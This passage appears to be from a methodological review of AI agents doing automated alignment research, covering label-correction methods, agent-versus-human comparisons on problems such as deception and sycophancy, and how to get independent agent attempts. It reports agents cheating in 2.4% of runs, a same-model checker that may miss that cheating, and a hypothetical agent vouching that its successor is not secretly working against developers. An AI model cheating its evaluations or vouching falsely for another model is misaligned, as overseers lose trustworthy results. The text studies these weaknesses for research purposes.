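The idea combines the teacher's labels with the large model's own comparison of two answers. The large model first compares the answers using several prompts, with the answers in both orders. The method then estimates how often the teacher's labels are correct on different kinds of examples, calculates a new label, and trains the student on it. It repeats these steps using the student's improved predictions.

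Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 60% of the time on similar examples, while the large model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. By Bayes' rule, the new probability for A is (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.39, so the method rejects the teacher's preference. If the large model instead gives A a 50% chance, the probability stays at 0.6 because the large model's estimate adds no information.

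Wen's group reports that roughly this happened in production, where the large model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model only to choose between the letters A and B. They think letting it reason first, or scoring it another way, might have produced stronger preferences.

Weak preferences plausibly caused the poor result, because the group observed them and the method depends on strong ones. But there is no evidence yet that better questions would have strengthened the preferences. The two answers in production data may be closer in quality, or the large model may be no better than the teacher at telling them apart. The idea that failed on code also depended on the student's untrained judgement. Both failures would make sense if ideas of this kind only work when the large model can already do much of the task.

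Three checks could help decide:

1. Researchers could take production examples with reliable labels and compare several ways of questioning the large model. This needs no training. If none gives stronger and more accurate preferences, the proposed explanation loses most of its appeal.
2. They could replace the large model's preferences with artificial ones, made from reliable labels with some errors added, and run the rest of the method. This would be a positive control, and neither account of the study mentions one. If the student still does not improve, the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the training code.
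3. If better questions do produce stronger preferences, they could repeat the trial. A clear gain would support the group's explanation, and a precise result near zero would count against it.

For now the trial is inconclusive even for this implementation, because the published accounts don't report how much true labels would have improved the model. Half a point would be half of the possible gain if true labels would have added one point, but only a twentieth of it if they would have added ten.

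The trial also provides little evidence about the agents' best idea. Anthropic's shorter account says the researchers tried the most effective method, but the technical post says the method they tried had a PGR of 0.78, well below 0.97. So the idea that had worked on both mathematics and code has probably not been tried in production.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), by a related group, compared agents with a larger number of people. Each team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth), by training a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time.

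The design follows several of the steps recommended above. Each agent writes a description of its method before it sees any results and can't change it afterwards. A separate AI checks that the code matches the description. The score combines three to five benchmarks, and a method gets zero if any of them fails to improve. Another benchmark stays hidden from the agents. The top method for each of the ten problems did better than the untrained model on that hidden benchmark.

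For seven of the problems, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and trained three models with each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scores, so luck inflates it, as Chen and colleagues point out. If all methods were equally good and each score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would be about 8 points too high on average, while the best of four human ideas, each averaged over three runs, would be about 2 points too high. A comparison on the hidden benchmark would be fairer.

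The low scores of the human ideas are also weak evidence against them. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, but each idea was implemented only once, without tuning. Attempts this shallow should count as inconclusive. Chen and colleagues likewise avoid treating the result as a direct comparison between people and agents.

They also launched 30 new runs in which agents started from a human idea and improved it. These did about as well as 30 runs without one. But the agents could abandon the human idea if something else worked better, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human ideas worked after tuning. To find out, the group could report the best score each run achieved before the agents abandoned the idea.

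As in Wen's study, the agents converged on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But in this study variety made little difference to the scores, and giving the five agents different human ideas did not help. Agents looking for a method that works may not need much variety if the literature already suggests one. However, hundreds of runs of nearly the same method provide very little evidence about the alternatives.

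Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), and none of the reported methods came from those runs. The model that confirmed the suspected cases also powered the agents, so it may have missed some of their cheating.

In an early test on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent worked directly on the larger model, so the test avoided the difficulty of transferring an idea from a small one. But the agent was optimising for this same audit, so the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

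### How to get separate attempts from agents

Agents from different companies may fail on the same problems. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) tested AI agents on 40 scientific tasks and found a median correlation of 0.77 between different agent set-ups' scores across tasks. If eight attempts at an alignment idea were correlated that strongly, they would measure the average success rate about as precisely as 1.25 independent attempts. This comparison is rough because some scientific tasks are hard for everyone, and groups of people might also have highly correlated scores.

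*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly working against its developers. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is very low, which could be a serious mistake because the same error in the agent's reasoning could affect all ten.

An organiser who wants separate attempts from agents should therefore run them differently from Anthropic's nine. For example, six agents could use models from three companies. Each would work on an isolated machine with no shared forum and start from a different design, chosen to rule out a different explanation for failure. All six would get the same neutral statement of the claim and have to pass a positive control. After they filed their first results, the organiser could open a forum and let them run crossed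 tests. At $22 per agent-hour, six agents working 90 hours each would cost about $12,000, though experiments with larger models would cost more.

At least one implementation should still come from people who have not seen the agents' work. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all missed an approach that most of the human teams had used, and another agent would probably have missed it too.
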